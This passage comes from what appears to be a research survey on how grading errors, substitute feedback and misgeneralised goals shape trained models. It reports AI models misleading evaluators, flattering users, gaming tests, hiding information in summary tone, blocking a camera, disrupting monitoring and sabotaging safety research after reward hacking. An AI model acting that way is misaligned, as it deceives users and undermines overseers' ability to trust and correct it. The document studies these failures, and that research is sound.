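Higher error rates lowered final accuracy whatever the type of error, and high enough rates caused a collapse. At the same total error rate, accuracy was lower when more of the errors were false positives. Tan and colleagues explain that a false negative only weakens the push towards right answers, whereas a false positive adds a push towards wrong ones. Grades that followed the answer the model favoured helped when that answer was right and did extra damage when it was wrong.

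According to Gupta and Joshi, the structure of an error determines what kind of outcome to expect, and the rate determines how much harm it does. Most of the evidence fits this, but the rate can also change the kind of outcome. Lowering the rate of the "python" error from 100% to 50%, for example, turned a collapse into a slight delay.

The survey's evidence is also narrow. Its distinction between random and systematic errors comes from a single study, the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues. Most of the tasks are mathematical, the policies rarely have more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results each come from one run or one pairing of policy and judge. The studies' methods differ so much that Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction of effects, not their size. They found no training studies of graders for long agent tasks.

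Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. This matters because Qwen models seem unusually tolerant of wrong grades and may also be unusually quick to exploit them. In one experiment, researchers first trained six models on examples, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking, and then used reinforcement learning. Two of the models, both Qwen, took up hacking within 100 updates of reinforcement learning, while a Llama model of similar size hardly hacked at all.

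## Are delay and cost harmful in themselves, or through the substitutes they invite?

In many of these experiments, researchers chose which errors the grader made. In practice, developers often use a flawed grader because the accurate one is too slow or too expensive. If most systematic errors start this way, delay and cost cause much of their harm indirectly, through the substitute grader.

### How a delay turns into a bias

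Suppose 1,000 people a month ask a chatbot about back pain, and it can recommend either daily exercises or a quick stretch. Six months later, 70% of those advised to exercise have recovered, compared with 40% of those advised to stretch. The developer doesn't want to wait six months for each result, so it trains the chatbot on the rating users give at the end of the conversation.

Ratings are a workable substitute for much of what the chatbot does, because clear and accurate answers tend to both please people and help them. But people like to hear that a quick stretch is enough, and they rate that advice half a star higher even though they recover less well with it. Training on ratings therefore teaches the chatbot to recommend the stretch, and collecting more ratings only makes it more certain to do so.

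A developer who waited would also lose recoveries, but Joulani and colleagues' argument about delay puts a limit on that loss. At most 6,000 verdicts on the stretch could be outstanding at once, so waiting would lose at most 6,000 × 0.3 = 1,800 recoveries. The chatbot trained on ratings loses 300 recoveries every month it gives the worse advice, so its total loss reaches 1,800 after six months and keeps growing.

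The merger forecasts discussed earlier went wrong in the same way, because the developer trained on the early verdicts instead of waiting for the rest.

Cost also leads to substitution, sometimes more than once. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) describes three rewards. The true reward comes from experts with unlimited time, who are too expensive to use at scale, so developers ask individual evaluators with a few minutes each. Even these evaluators are too expensive to consult at every training step, so a model or program imitates them. The policy trains on the imitated reward, which can contain errors from both substitutions.

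### Ratings before and after the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when people rate advice before they know how it turned out. Their chatbot helps a shopper who wants, for example, an 8K television. The chatbot can see the features of three televisions, but the shopper has to ask about them. The shopper then buys one or leaves.

The true utility is 0 if the shopper buys nothing and −1 if the television lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable television divided by the price paid, so a shopper who pays $1,600 when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,000 scores 0.625.

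A language model played the shoppers and compared pairs of conversations to produce the training feedback. In one version, it judged them immediately. In the other, it judged them after a simulation showed whether the purchase met the shopper's needs. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
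| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of shoppers bought something unsuitable. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that televisions had features they lacked.

Liang and colleagues also tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Participants initially gave the two chatbots nearly the same ratings, 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the other. After buyers learned what they had bought, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate was 64% for the first and 23% for the second.

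An immediate rating depends on what the shopper expects, and the chatbot can raise expectations by lying. It can't change a television's resolution. This is also why a fairly inaccurate simulator still helped, since the chatbot's claims to the shopper don't affect the simulator's mistakes. (The chatbot could still gain by steering shoppers towards products that the simulator overrates.)

Neither version involved a real wait, so the comparison isolates the effect of judging too early. But the outcome here is easy to simulate because it can be looked up in a table. A simulator would have much more trouble predicting whether a course of exercises will cure someone's back pain.

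Liang and colleagues also prove that the evaluator doesn't need to see every consequence. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, ignoring everything after step N changes the difference in value between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) · (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 points when the evaluator sees only the conversation. It falls to about 1.1 when the evaluator also sees the next 20 steps, and to about 0.05 with the next 50. The result is less reassuring for something like smoking, where the worst consequences come late and matter as much as the early ones.

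### Evaluators with a few minutes each

Wen and colleagues studied what a policy learns when its training reward imitates fallible evaluators. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then judged whether the outputs were correct, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

For the questions, the researchers trained one reward model on judgments of similar answers and another on general comparisons of chatbots. For programs, they rewarded code in training if it passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

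| Task and training reward | Change in approval | False positive rate before training | False positive rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on the true reward instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often.

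These results are weaker evidence against hurried feedback than they look. The three-minute limit applied to the final evaluation, while the people whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit. False positives still rose just as much with that reward.

The experiments themselves also had major bugs in their code, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training setup cut passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from the text. A model can still learn to be persuasive under those conditions, much as models seem most likely to exploit loopholes when honest success is rare. After the bugs were fixed and a newer model was used, training with the general reward greatly improved correctness instead.

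Chandna and colleagues criticised the other two versions but didn't re-run them. They also don't dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The shopping experiment is now better evidence for that claim.

### Quick ratings in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

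OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The evaluation results looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but this trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so it was likely to share that reward's bias.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

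This fits the idea that substitutes cause the harm, though it isn't a controlled test. The update changed several things at once, including how the model used memories of past conversations, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also had some better feedback before the release. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction.

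### When a substitute is safe

Economists often have to judge a policy before its results are in. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025; working paper 2019) sets out when short-term measures can stand in for a long-term outcome.

Suppose a government wants to know whether smaller classes raise graduation rates. It has an experiment that shows how class size affects test scores, and older records that link pupils' scores to graduation. The *surrogate index* is the graduation rate that the older records predict from a pupil's scores and background. In the simplest case,

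effect on graduation = b₁ × (effect on maths score) + b₂ × (effect on reading score)

where b₁ and b₂ come from the older records. If smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, and each point goes with 0.5 and 1 percentage points more graduation respectively, the predicted effect is 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 4 percentage points. This is correct under three conditions:

- Unconfoundedness: among pupils with similar backgrounds, class size in the experiment is as good as random.
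- Surrogacy: once the scores and background are known, class size says nothing more about who will graduate. This fails if small classes also build social skills that the tests miss.
- Comparability: pupils with the same scores and background graduate at the same rate in the experiment as in the older records.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on nine years of results from a Californian job-training programme. They were able to estimate the programme's long-term effect on employment in one location from employment in the first six quarters, using records from three other locations.

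A policy in training can easily break the last two conditions. Athey and colleagues give the example of advertisements judged by clicks. Suppose 10% of people who clicked on past, informative advertisements bought the product. If a clickbait advertisement gets 200 clicks, we would predict 20 sales from those records. But if only 1% of people who click on clickbait buy the product, the advertisement produces only 2 sales. Adding a second measure, such as time spent on the website, would reduce the error. But a policy trained on both measures may find ways to keep people on the website without interesting them in the product.

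Athey and colleagues prove that the core conditions can't be tested with the two datasets, because neither contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome. A developer therefore has to wait for at least some real outcomes to find out whether the substitute works.

Online platforms have done this many times. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of the experts thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions. In 200 experiments at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

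The exceptions often involve the quality of content. Facebook stopped penalising clickbait and similar low-quality content for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube demoted "trashy" videos. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months.

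A 95% success rate is less reassuring for training than for choosing between two versions of a website. Training tries a huge number of behaviours and keeps those that score highest, so it may well select the exceptions. In one workshop participant's example, engagement after seven days may predict engagement after sixty, but a team can game the first figure by sending everyone a notification on day seven.

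A careful substitute can still be a good training target. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of learning which customers to target. Optimising for revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat existing practice. A surrogate index did better. Sigerson and colleagues report that it produced results similar to training on the true long-term outcome, although the comparison had little statistical power.

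### Approval before the outcome

In the shopping experiment, feedback became more reliable when the judge knew the outcome. But on longer tasks, this knowledge can make feedback less reliable, because the policy may have interfered with how the outcome is measured.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a language model that writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A grader checks that the tests are correct but not that they are thorough. The model's own tests then grade its program.

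Suppose a model writes tests and then a program that is scored on them. Thorough and trivial tests both score 0.9, but the program scores 0.5 on thorough tests and 1.0 on trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with later rewards as well as its own, so thorough tests receive a total of 1.4 and trivial tests receive 1.9, and the model learns to write trivial tests. This is *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an early step makes a later reward easier to get.

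MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) gives each step credit only for its own reward. To encourage planning, this reward can include an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what happens next. In the example, both kinds of test earn 0.9, so training doesn't favour trivial ones. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs, as measured by a separate set of thorough tests.

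In a second task, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than a Welsh one. It did not learn to do this with MONA.

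The hidden code reappeared when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on outcomes. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and rewarded the summary according to the copy's decision. The model then learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to the rewarded answer.

Hindsight removed the incentive to deceive in the shopping experiment but restored it in the loan experiment, because the policy could influence different things in each. The shopping chatbot could manipulate the shopper's expectations but not the television's features. In the loan task, the policy could influence the decision that determined its reward, while an overseer judging only the summary had no reason to reward a hidden code. Early feedback is therefore safer in some tasks and late feedback in others.

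MONA gives up strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer approving each move would probably have rejected it. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that stores the expected answers. A policy can still learn to persuade the overseer that a bad step is good.

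Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025. Their language-model tasks had only two steps, and they studied longer tasks in a simple grid game. An agent in that game was more likely to block a camera and collect extra rewards when it optimised over a longer stretch of the future.

### What else happens during the wait

If the developer of the back-pain chatbot waits six months to see whether users recover, they may change jobs, see a surgeon or get better on their own in the meantime. These events add only noise if they are equally common whatever the chatbot recommended. But if people with mild pain are more likely to ask for a quick fix, and the chatbot suggests a stretch, the stretch gets credit for recoveries that would have happened anyway. The developer has then replaced a biased rating with a confounded outcome.

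Assigning the advice at random would remove this confounding but not the noise. A good substitute can be more precise than the real outcome because it leaves out much of what happens later. In the job-training study, the estimate from the first six quarters had a standard error 35% smaller than that of the estimate from the full nine years. Matching that precision with the real outcome would take about 2.4 times as many participants.

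Without random assignment, long-term data can be badly misleading. Sigerson and colleagues describe a 21-month experiment on advertising at Pandora, a music service. Researchers compared its results with estimates from a range of methods that didn't use the random assignment. Those estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign.

Hidden causes can also confound the past data used to build a surrogate index, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains. Suppose people with more free time use an app more and also keep it longer. In past data, each extra hour of use a week goes with 3 percentage points more retention, but the hour itself raises retention by only 1 point. If a change adds an hour of use but also annoys people, and the annoyance lowers retention by 2 points, the index would predict a 3-point gain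 when retention would actually fall by 1 point.

Long waits cause another problem when the system keeps changing. If a developer updates a chatbot every month, a user's situation after a year may reflect twelve different versions. Even a randomised experiment that compares these users with people who never had the chatbot measures the combined effect of all the versions, and can't easily isolate the effect of one update.

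Platforms therefore tend to make decisions with quick measures and use slow experiments to check those measures. The workshop participants agreed that even a few long experiments can show whether a substitute works, though building one from experiments alone takes many more. The checks don't transfer well between kinds of change, so a measure that works for notifications may mislead a team that is changing how it ranks content. Platforms also tend to stop obviously bad changes early, so they have less long-term evidence about harmful changes than about helpful ones.

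## Can accurate feedback still teach the wrong goal?

In the last few sections, policies learned the wrong behavior because a grader rewarded something it shouldn't have. But a policy can also learn the wrong goal when every reward is correct. A simulated mouse was rewarded only for reaching the cheese in its maze, yet it learned to run to the corner.

### Two goals, one set of rewards

Suppose a developer trains the mouse on 1,000 levels, all with the cheese in the top left corner. Every route that reaches the cheese reaches the corner at the same moment, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" give every attempt the same reward. The policy gradient depends on the goal only through the reward, so each update, and therefore the final policy, is the same under both goals. Making the feedback instant, free and perfectly accurate would not change this, and neither would adding a million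 more levels of the same kind.

Now suppose the cheese is somewhere else in 20 of the levels. On those levels, the agent earns a point only by running to the cheese, not the corner, so the updates start to reinforce going to the cheese.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that the problem can arise even when the two goals reward some attempts differently, as long as they have the same best policies in every training situation. A system that pursues the wrong goal perfectly everywhere then also behaves perfectly in training, so training may produce a system that competently pursues the wrong goal outside those situations. The proof doesn't show how likely this is.

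A few levels that separate the goals may not be enough either. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* considers training that stops once the average reward is within ε of the best possible. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the levels separates the goals, a policy that pursues the wrong goal loses at most α on average. Training can therefore stop with the wrong goal in place whenever

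α ≤ ε

With 20 separating levels in 1,000, α is 0.02. Random noise makes this loss harder to detect. A grader with a J of 0.6 would shrink it from 0.02 to 0.012.

### Coins, spheres and shields

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem, including one in the video game CoinRun. The player starts on the left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

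An agent like this still picks up many coins by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference, so a developer who looked only at how many coins the agent got could easily misread what it had learned.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomisation reduced it further. The necessary share depends on the task. In the minimax regret experiments, ordinary training needed about 1% separating levels when the cheese was usually on a dish, but about 10% when it was usually in the corner.

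It also matters how different the levels that separate the two goals are. In another maze experiment, the CoinRun researchers placed the cheese at random within a region surrounding the corner. The mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere as the region grew, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) added examples in which the training situations differed from the test in less obvious ways. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, often accompanied by a bot that knew the order. The agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in a bad order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe the penalties it was collecting, and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

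In another example, an agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. The researchers trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes, because its training included time without monsters.

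### Language models and agents

A language model can pick up an unintended rule without any reinforcement learning. In the same 2022 paper, Gopher received ten worked examples of evaluating an expression such as "x + y − 3", in which the model asked the user for the two unknown values and then answered. When given "6 + 2", Gopher asked, "What's 6?" The ten examples fit both the rule of asking only when necessary and the rule of always asking something first.

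Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, found a similar confusion in an agent trained by reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, with web search and a Python interpreter as tools, and rewarded it for correct final answers. They gave every factual question an irrelevant label that looked like a web-index reference. In training, a model that searched whenever it saw the label would have behaved like one that searched whenever it needed a fact.

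The researchers then put the label on primary-school mathematics problems. The model searched on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the label. Its accuracy hardly changed (83.0% with the label and 84.4% without), so a test of final answers would not have revealed the habit. The model's mistake is in its choice of method rather than its goal, but it arises in the same way.

Separating examples removed this habit too, but only when they made up a larger share of the training data. Yang and colleagues used another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, and varied how often it accompanied factual questions. When 80% of the questions with the cue were factual, the cue still raised searching on hard mathematics problems by 11.7 percentage points. When 70% were factual, the effect disappeared. The researchers ran each version only once, so the exact threshold is uncertain, but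 30% separating examples is far more than the 2% that made such a difference in CoinRun.

Correct labels can also fail when a model is tested in the same kinds of situations it was trained on. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, researchers used a prompt that encouraged a model to cheat, discarded every response that did cheat, and trained the model on the honest responses with the prompt removed. The trained model cheated more. The researchers think it learned from the reasoning in those responses, which discussed cheating more than usual. In a later analysis, they found that 32% of the training responses said they intended to pass the tests and 20% pointed out that one of the tests was wrong.

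The labels covered only the outcome, while training reinforced the whole response, including the model's reasoning about the tests. But half of the responses didn't mention a test, so explicit reasoning may not fully explain the result.

### When a reward model learns the wrong goal

In RLHF, the reward model can misgeneralize too. Tien, He and colleagues studied this with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They used each task's true reward to label 52,326 pairs of attempts, so every label was correct, and trained a reward model on the labels. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

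| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the worse policy. The policies therefore did well on the reward they were trained to maximize, and the error was in the reward model.

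In nearly all of the feeding robot's training attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Suppose the true reward loses one point for each centimetre between spoon and mouth, so that a spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth scores −10 and a spoon at the mouth scores 0. A simple rule that gives more points the further back the spoon goes can produce the same two scores. But when the spoon is 10 cm behind the mouth, the true reward is −10 and the simple rule gives +10. The reward model learned something like the simple rule, and the robot learned to move the spoon past the patient's head.

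A mouse that has learned the wrong goal causes no problems until someone moves the cheese. The feeding robot instead sought out the positions where the two rules disagreed, because the wrong rule gave its highest scores there. This affects the policy in the same way as the systematic error described in earlier sections, even though all the original labels were correct.

Tien and colleagues found several things that made the problem worse:

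- Irrelevant information. In the reaching task, the reward model could see how fast the arm was turning, which happened to go with slightly higher rewards in the data. The policy learned to spin the arm. The more such features the researchers removed, the better the policy did.
- Missing information. When the reward model couldn't observe what happened to the food, success at feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0% in one comparison. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited view succeeded 99.0% of the time.
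- Noise. Performance dropped sharply when a simulated rater made random mistakes, even though the reward model's test accuracy stayed high.

Tien and colleagues' result for noise suggests that noise can do more than slow learning. One simulated rater got fewer than 3% of comparisons wrong, mostly close calls, yet adding more of this rater's comparisons seemed to make the policy worse. Aouad and colleagues had found that extra labels helped even when a third of them were reversed, but they only selected or reweighted existing responses. Tien and colleagues' policies could explore behaviour that was absent from the reward model's training data.

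More comparisons and larger reward models often failed to help even without noise. The main exception was a running robot whose true reward depended almost entirely on its speed. With enough data, its reward model ranked the better policy about as high as the worse one, or higher. The itch-scratching robot improved greatly when the researchers gave its reward model a ready-made signal for a successful scratch, which the model had failed to learn from positions and forces.

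### Is this a problem with feedback?

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) treats the mistakes of the reward model and the CoinRun agent as related forms of causal confusion, in which a learner relies on something that only accompanies the true cause. If the mistakes are described this way, the feedback may not be to blame. The CoinRun researchers changed 2% of the levels and the shield researchers lengthened the episodes, and neither had to improve the grader.

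The learner's built-in tendencies also affect what it learns. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. Both trained on the same levels and rewards, but they learned different things. The reward estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, but when the researchers made that wall permeable, the part that chose actions carried on through it every time. Yang and colleagues' labels also had unequal effects. Labels that suggested a search raised searching on mathematics problems by up to 39.2 points, while a label that suggested computer code, attached to the same factual questions, raised it by at most 3.5.

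Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict such preferences. They trained 108 agents to reach an object, such as a red cross, in a maze, then trained some of them on a second object. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects, using 276 pairs. Nothing in training had rewarded one choice over another, but the agents' choices were fairly consistent. The choices tended to depend on shape more than colour, and goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second.

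Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the rewarded object's total to a fixed level, and more noticeable features get more of the increase. Suppose the level is 5 and shape gains four times as much as colour. After training on a red cross, "cross" is worth 4 and "red" is worth 1, so the agent strongly prefers a blue cross to a red ring. If it then trains on a black cross, that object is already worth 4, so its value rises by only 1, and "black" gets 0.2 of that point. "Black" would have got 1 if the agent had trained on the black cross from the start.

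The full model was fitted only to agents trained in one stage, but it also predicted the choices of agents trained in two. However, the mazes were small, there was only one training run per agent, and the agents' preferences may not carry over to other systems. In one of the CoinRun researchers' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line favoured colour over shape, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

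The case for blaming feedback starts with how little information a reward contains. A score for reaching the cheese doesn't show why the mouse went there. *Goal Misgeneralization* suggests using tools that examine a system's internal computation, so that developers can select for systems that behave well for good reasons. In principle, this could distinguish between two goals without changing any levels, although a deceptive system might learn to fool the tools too.

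Yang and colleagues tried a simpler kind of extra feedback, a half-point penalty for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary. It almost eliminated the unwanted searches. It is less clear why the penalty worked, because the label still appeared only on factual questions, where a search was often justified. The judge may have rejected enough of those searches to weaken the link between label and reward, or the model may have learned to search less in general. The researchers tested the penalty only on mathematics problems, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

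Varied training also needs accurate feedback in unusual situations. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in only 200 of 10,000 maze levels, and a faulty grader rewards reaching the corner in those 200. The grader is right on the other 9,800 levels but still teaches the wrong goal. The minimax regret researchers assume that rewards are reliable on levels where the two goals differ, and acknowledge that in practice they may not be.

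The researchers' remedy has a similar weakness. It trains the policy more often on levels where the policy's reward is furthest below the best possible reward. A mouse that runs to the corner does badly when the cheese is elsewhere, so it trains on more of those levels. In the corner maze, this worked when only 1% of the original levels distinguished between the two goals. But the method has to estimate the best possible reward, and in a harder game with keys and chests, poor estimates made one version do worse than ordinary training.

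Overall, the evidence suggests that wrong goals come mostly from the training situations and the learner. Faster or cheaper grading can help indirectly if the developer uses the savings to train on a wider range of situations, but the developer still has to know what to vary. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a hypothetical assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's social life. Because she always met her friends in restaurants, the assistant might learn to book restaurants instead of asking what she wants, and nobody would have thought to include a pandemic in its training.

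The same paper suggests that a system could keep several goals that fit its training and ask a person when those goals call for different actions. For the mouse, one answer about a level with the cheese away from the corner would show whether it should seek the cheese or the corner. A system with thousands of possible goals might have to ask so often that it would be of little use.

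## Do reward errors on one task change what a model pursues elsewhere?

The mouse's rewards were correct when it learned to run to the corner of the maze, but incorrect rewards may do wider damage. If a model earns full marks by cheating on coding tests, it may only become a worse programmer, or it may learn that looking successful matters more than doing what people want. In the second case, the reward error causes goal drift, and the model could behave badly even on tasks that were graded correctly or not graded at all.

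### From insecure code to malice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code that the user hadn't asked for. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on narrow bad behaviour leads to much broader and worse behaviour.

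GPT-4o learned this by imitating examples, without any rewards. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) showed that rewards can have the same effect. The team used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning model o3-mini on code and on health, legal and car-maintenance advice, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. As training went on, the models gave more malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world.

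o3-mini can't have learned what a malicious character is like from the reward, which is only a number. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model already represented such a character and that training made it more active. In GPT-4o, they found an internal feature they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

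A grader that prefers wrong answers has a J close to −1, and few developers would build one by accident. The same team also trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, which is a more realistic error. That model still scored 0% for broad misalignment, but it deceived people, made things up and undermined oversight more often than before.

### Anthropic's coding tasks

The best-known experiment with realistic errors is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which used coding tasks from the company's own training. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), the model first learned about a few ways to pass tests without solving the problem, either from its prompt or from thousands of invented documents, such as news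 articles and blog posts. It then trained on tasks where these tricks worked.

After the model learned to cheat on coding tests, its behaviour changed in other settings too. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes drastic increases in deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research. The model also cooperated with malicious actors and pretended to share its developers' aims. The documents had not increased misalignment before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that the rewarded cheating was responsible.

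Anthropic found three ways to reduce the spread: preventing the cheating, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, and adding varied safety training with human feedback. The variety mattered because ordinary human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether cheating spreads when models learn it by imitation. The researchers trained models on toy conversations, many of them unrelated to computers, in which an assistant games the way its work is scored. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026), the models went on to cheat at unfamiliar tasks, including more realistic ones, and in more serious ways, but only some of them also became misaligned in other respects.

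### Permission to cheat

Telling a model during training that it may misbehave is called *inoculation prompting*. The policy gradient makes a rewarded response more likely given its prompt, so rewarding a model for cheating after it was told to solve the problem properly reinforces disobedience as well as cheating. If the prompt allows cheating, the same response is consistent with the instructions, and the reward doesn't reinforce disobedience. Rogero gives roughly this explanation but notes that researchers still understand the effect poorly.

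*Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025) proposes that the prompt leaves the model less to learn, because it already brings out the behaviour that training would otherwise instil. *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025) gives a simple mathematical model of this idea. Suppose a model starts out cheating on 5% of tasks, and a grader's errors push it to 90%. Without a prompt that allows cheating, training adds 85 percentage points. If such a prompt raises the starting rate to 70%, training adds only 20 points. If half of that increase carries over to ordinary prompts, the model ends up cheating on 15% of tasks under those prompts, instead of 90%.

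This also suggests an easy way to choose a prompt, since a developer can measure before training how much cheating each one brings out. However, useful skills learned under the special prompt may also carry over only partly.

Inoculation can also leave a model prone to bad behaviour when a prompt contains a particular cue. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they repeated this prompt in later tests on other subjects, 21.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if the training answers had come from another model, and 11.6% if they had come from GPT-4.1 itself. The second case is closer to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts, but the training was still by imitation.

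Other remedies have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misalignment in a model trained on insecure code by then training it on about 120 examples of secure code, but standard tests may miss what remains. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat, under 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. The figure rose to 22.3% when they asked for answers in a format that resembled the code.

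Stopping training earlier may avoid some of the problem. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied 12 open models and found that misalignment appeared late, after the models had nearly finished learning their training task. These models also learned by imitation, and misalignment may develop differently in a model that is still discovering how to cheat.

The wording of a prompt seems to matter less once a model has learned to cheat. Rogero reproduces a 2025 test by the evaluation group METR in which a model cheated on 80% of attempts with the original prompt. It still cheated on 80% when asked not to cheat, and on 95% when asked to use only methods the task's designer probably intended.

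### Attempts to repeat the result

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, used openly available models and tasks to try to reproduce Anthropic's experiment. They trained four models on competitive programming problems where three known tricks made cheating possible. The table shows some of the models that learned to cheat. The average covers six evaluations, two of which added nothing to it.

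| Model | Learned about the tricks from | Average misalignment | Framing a colleague | Disrupting monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
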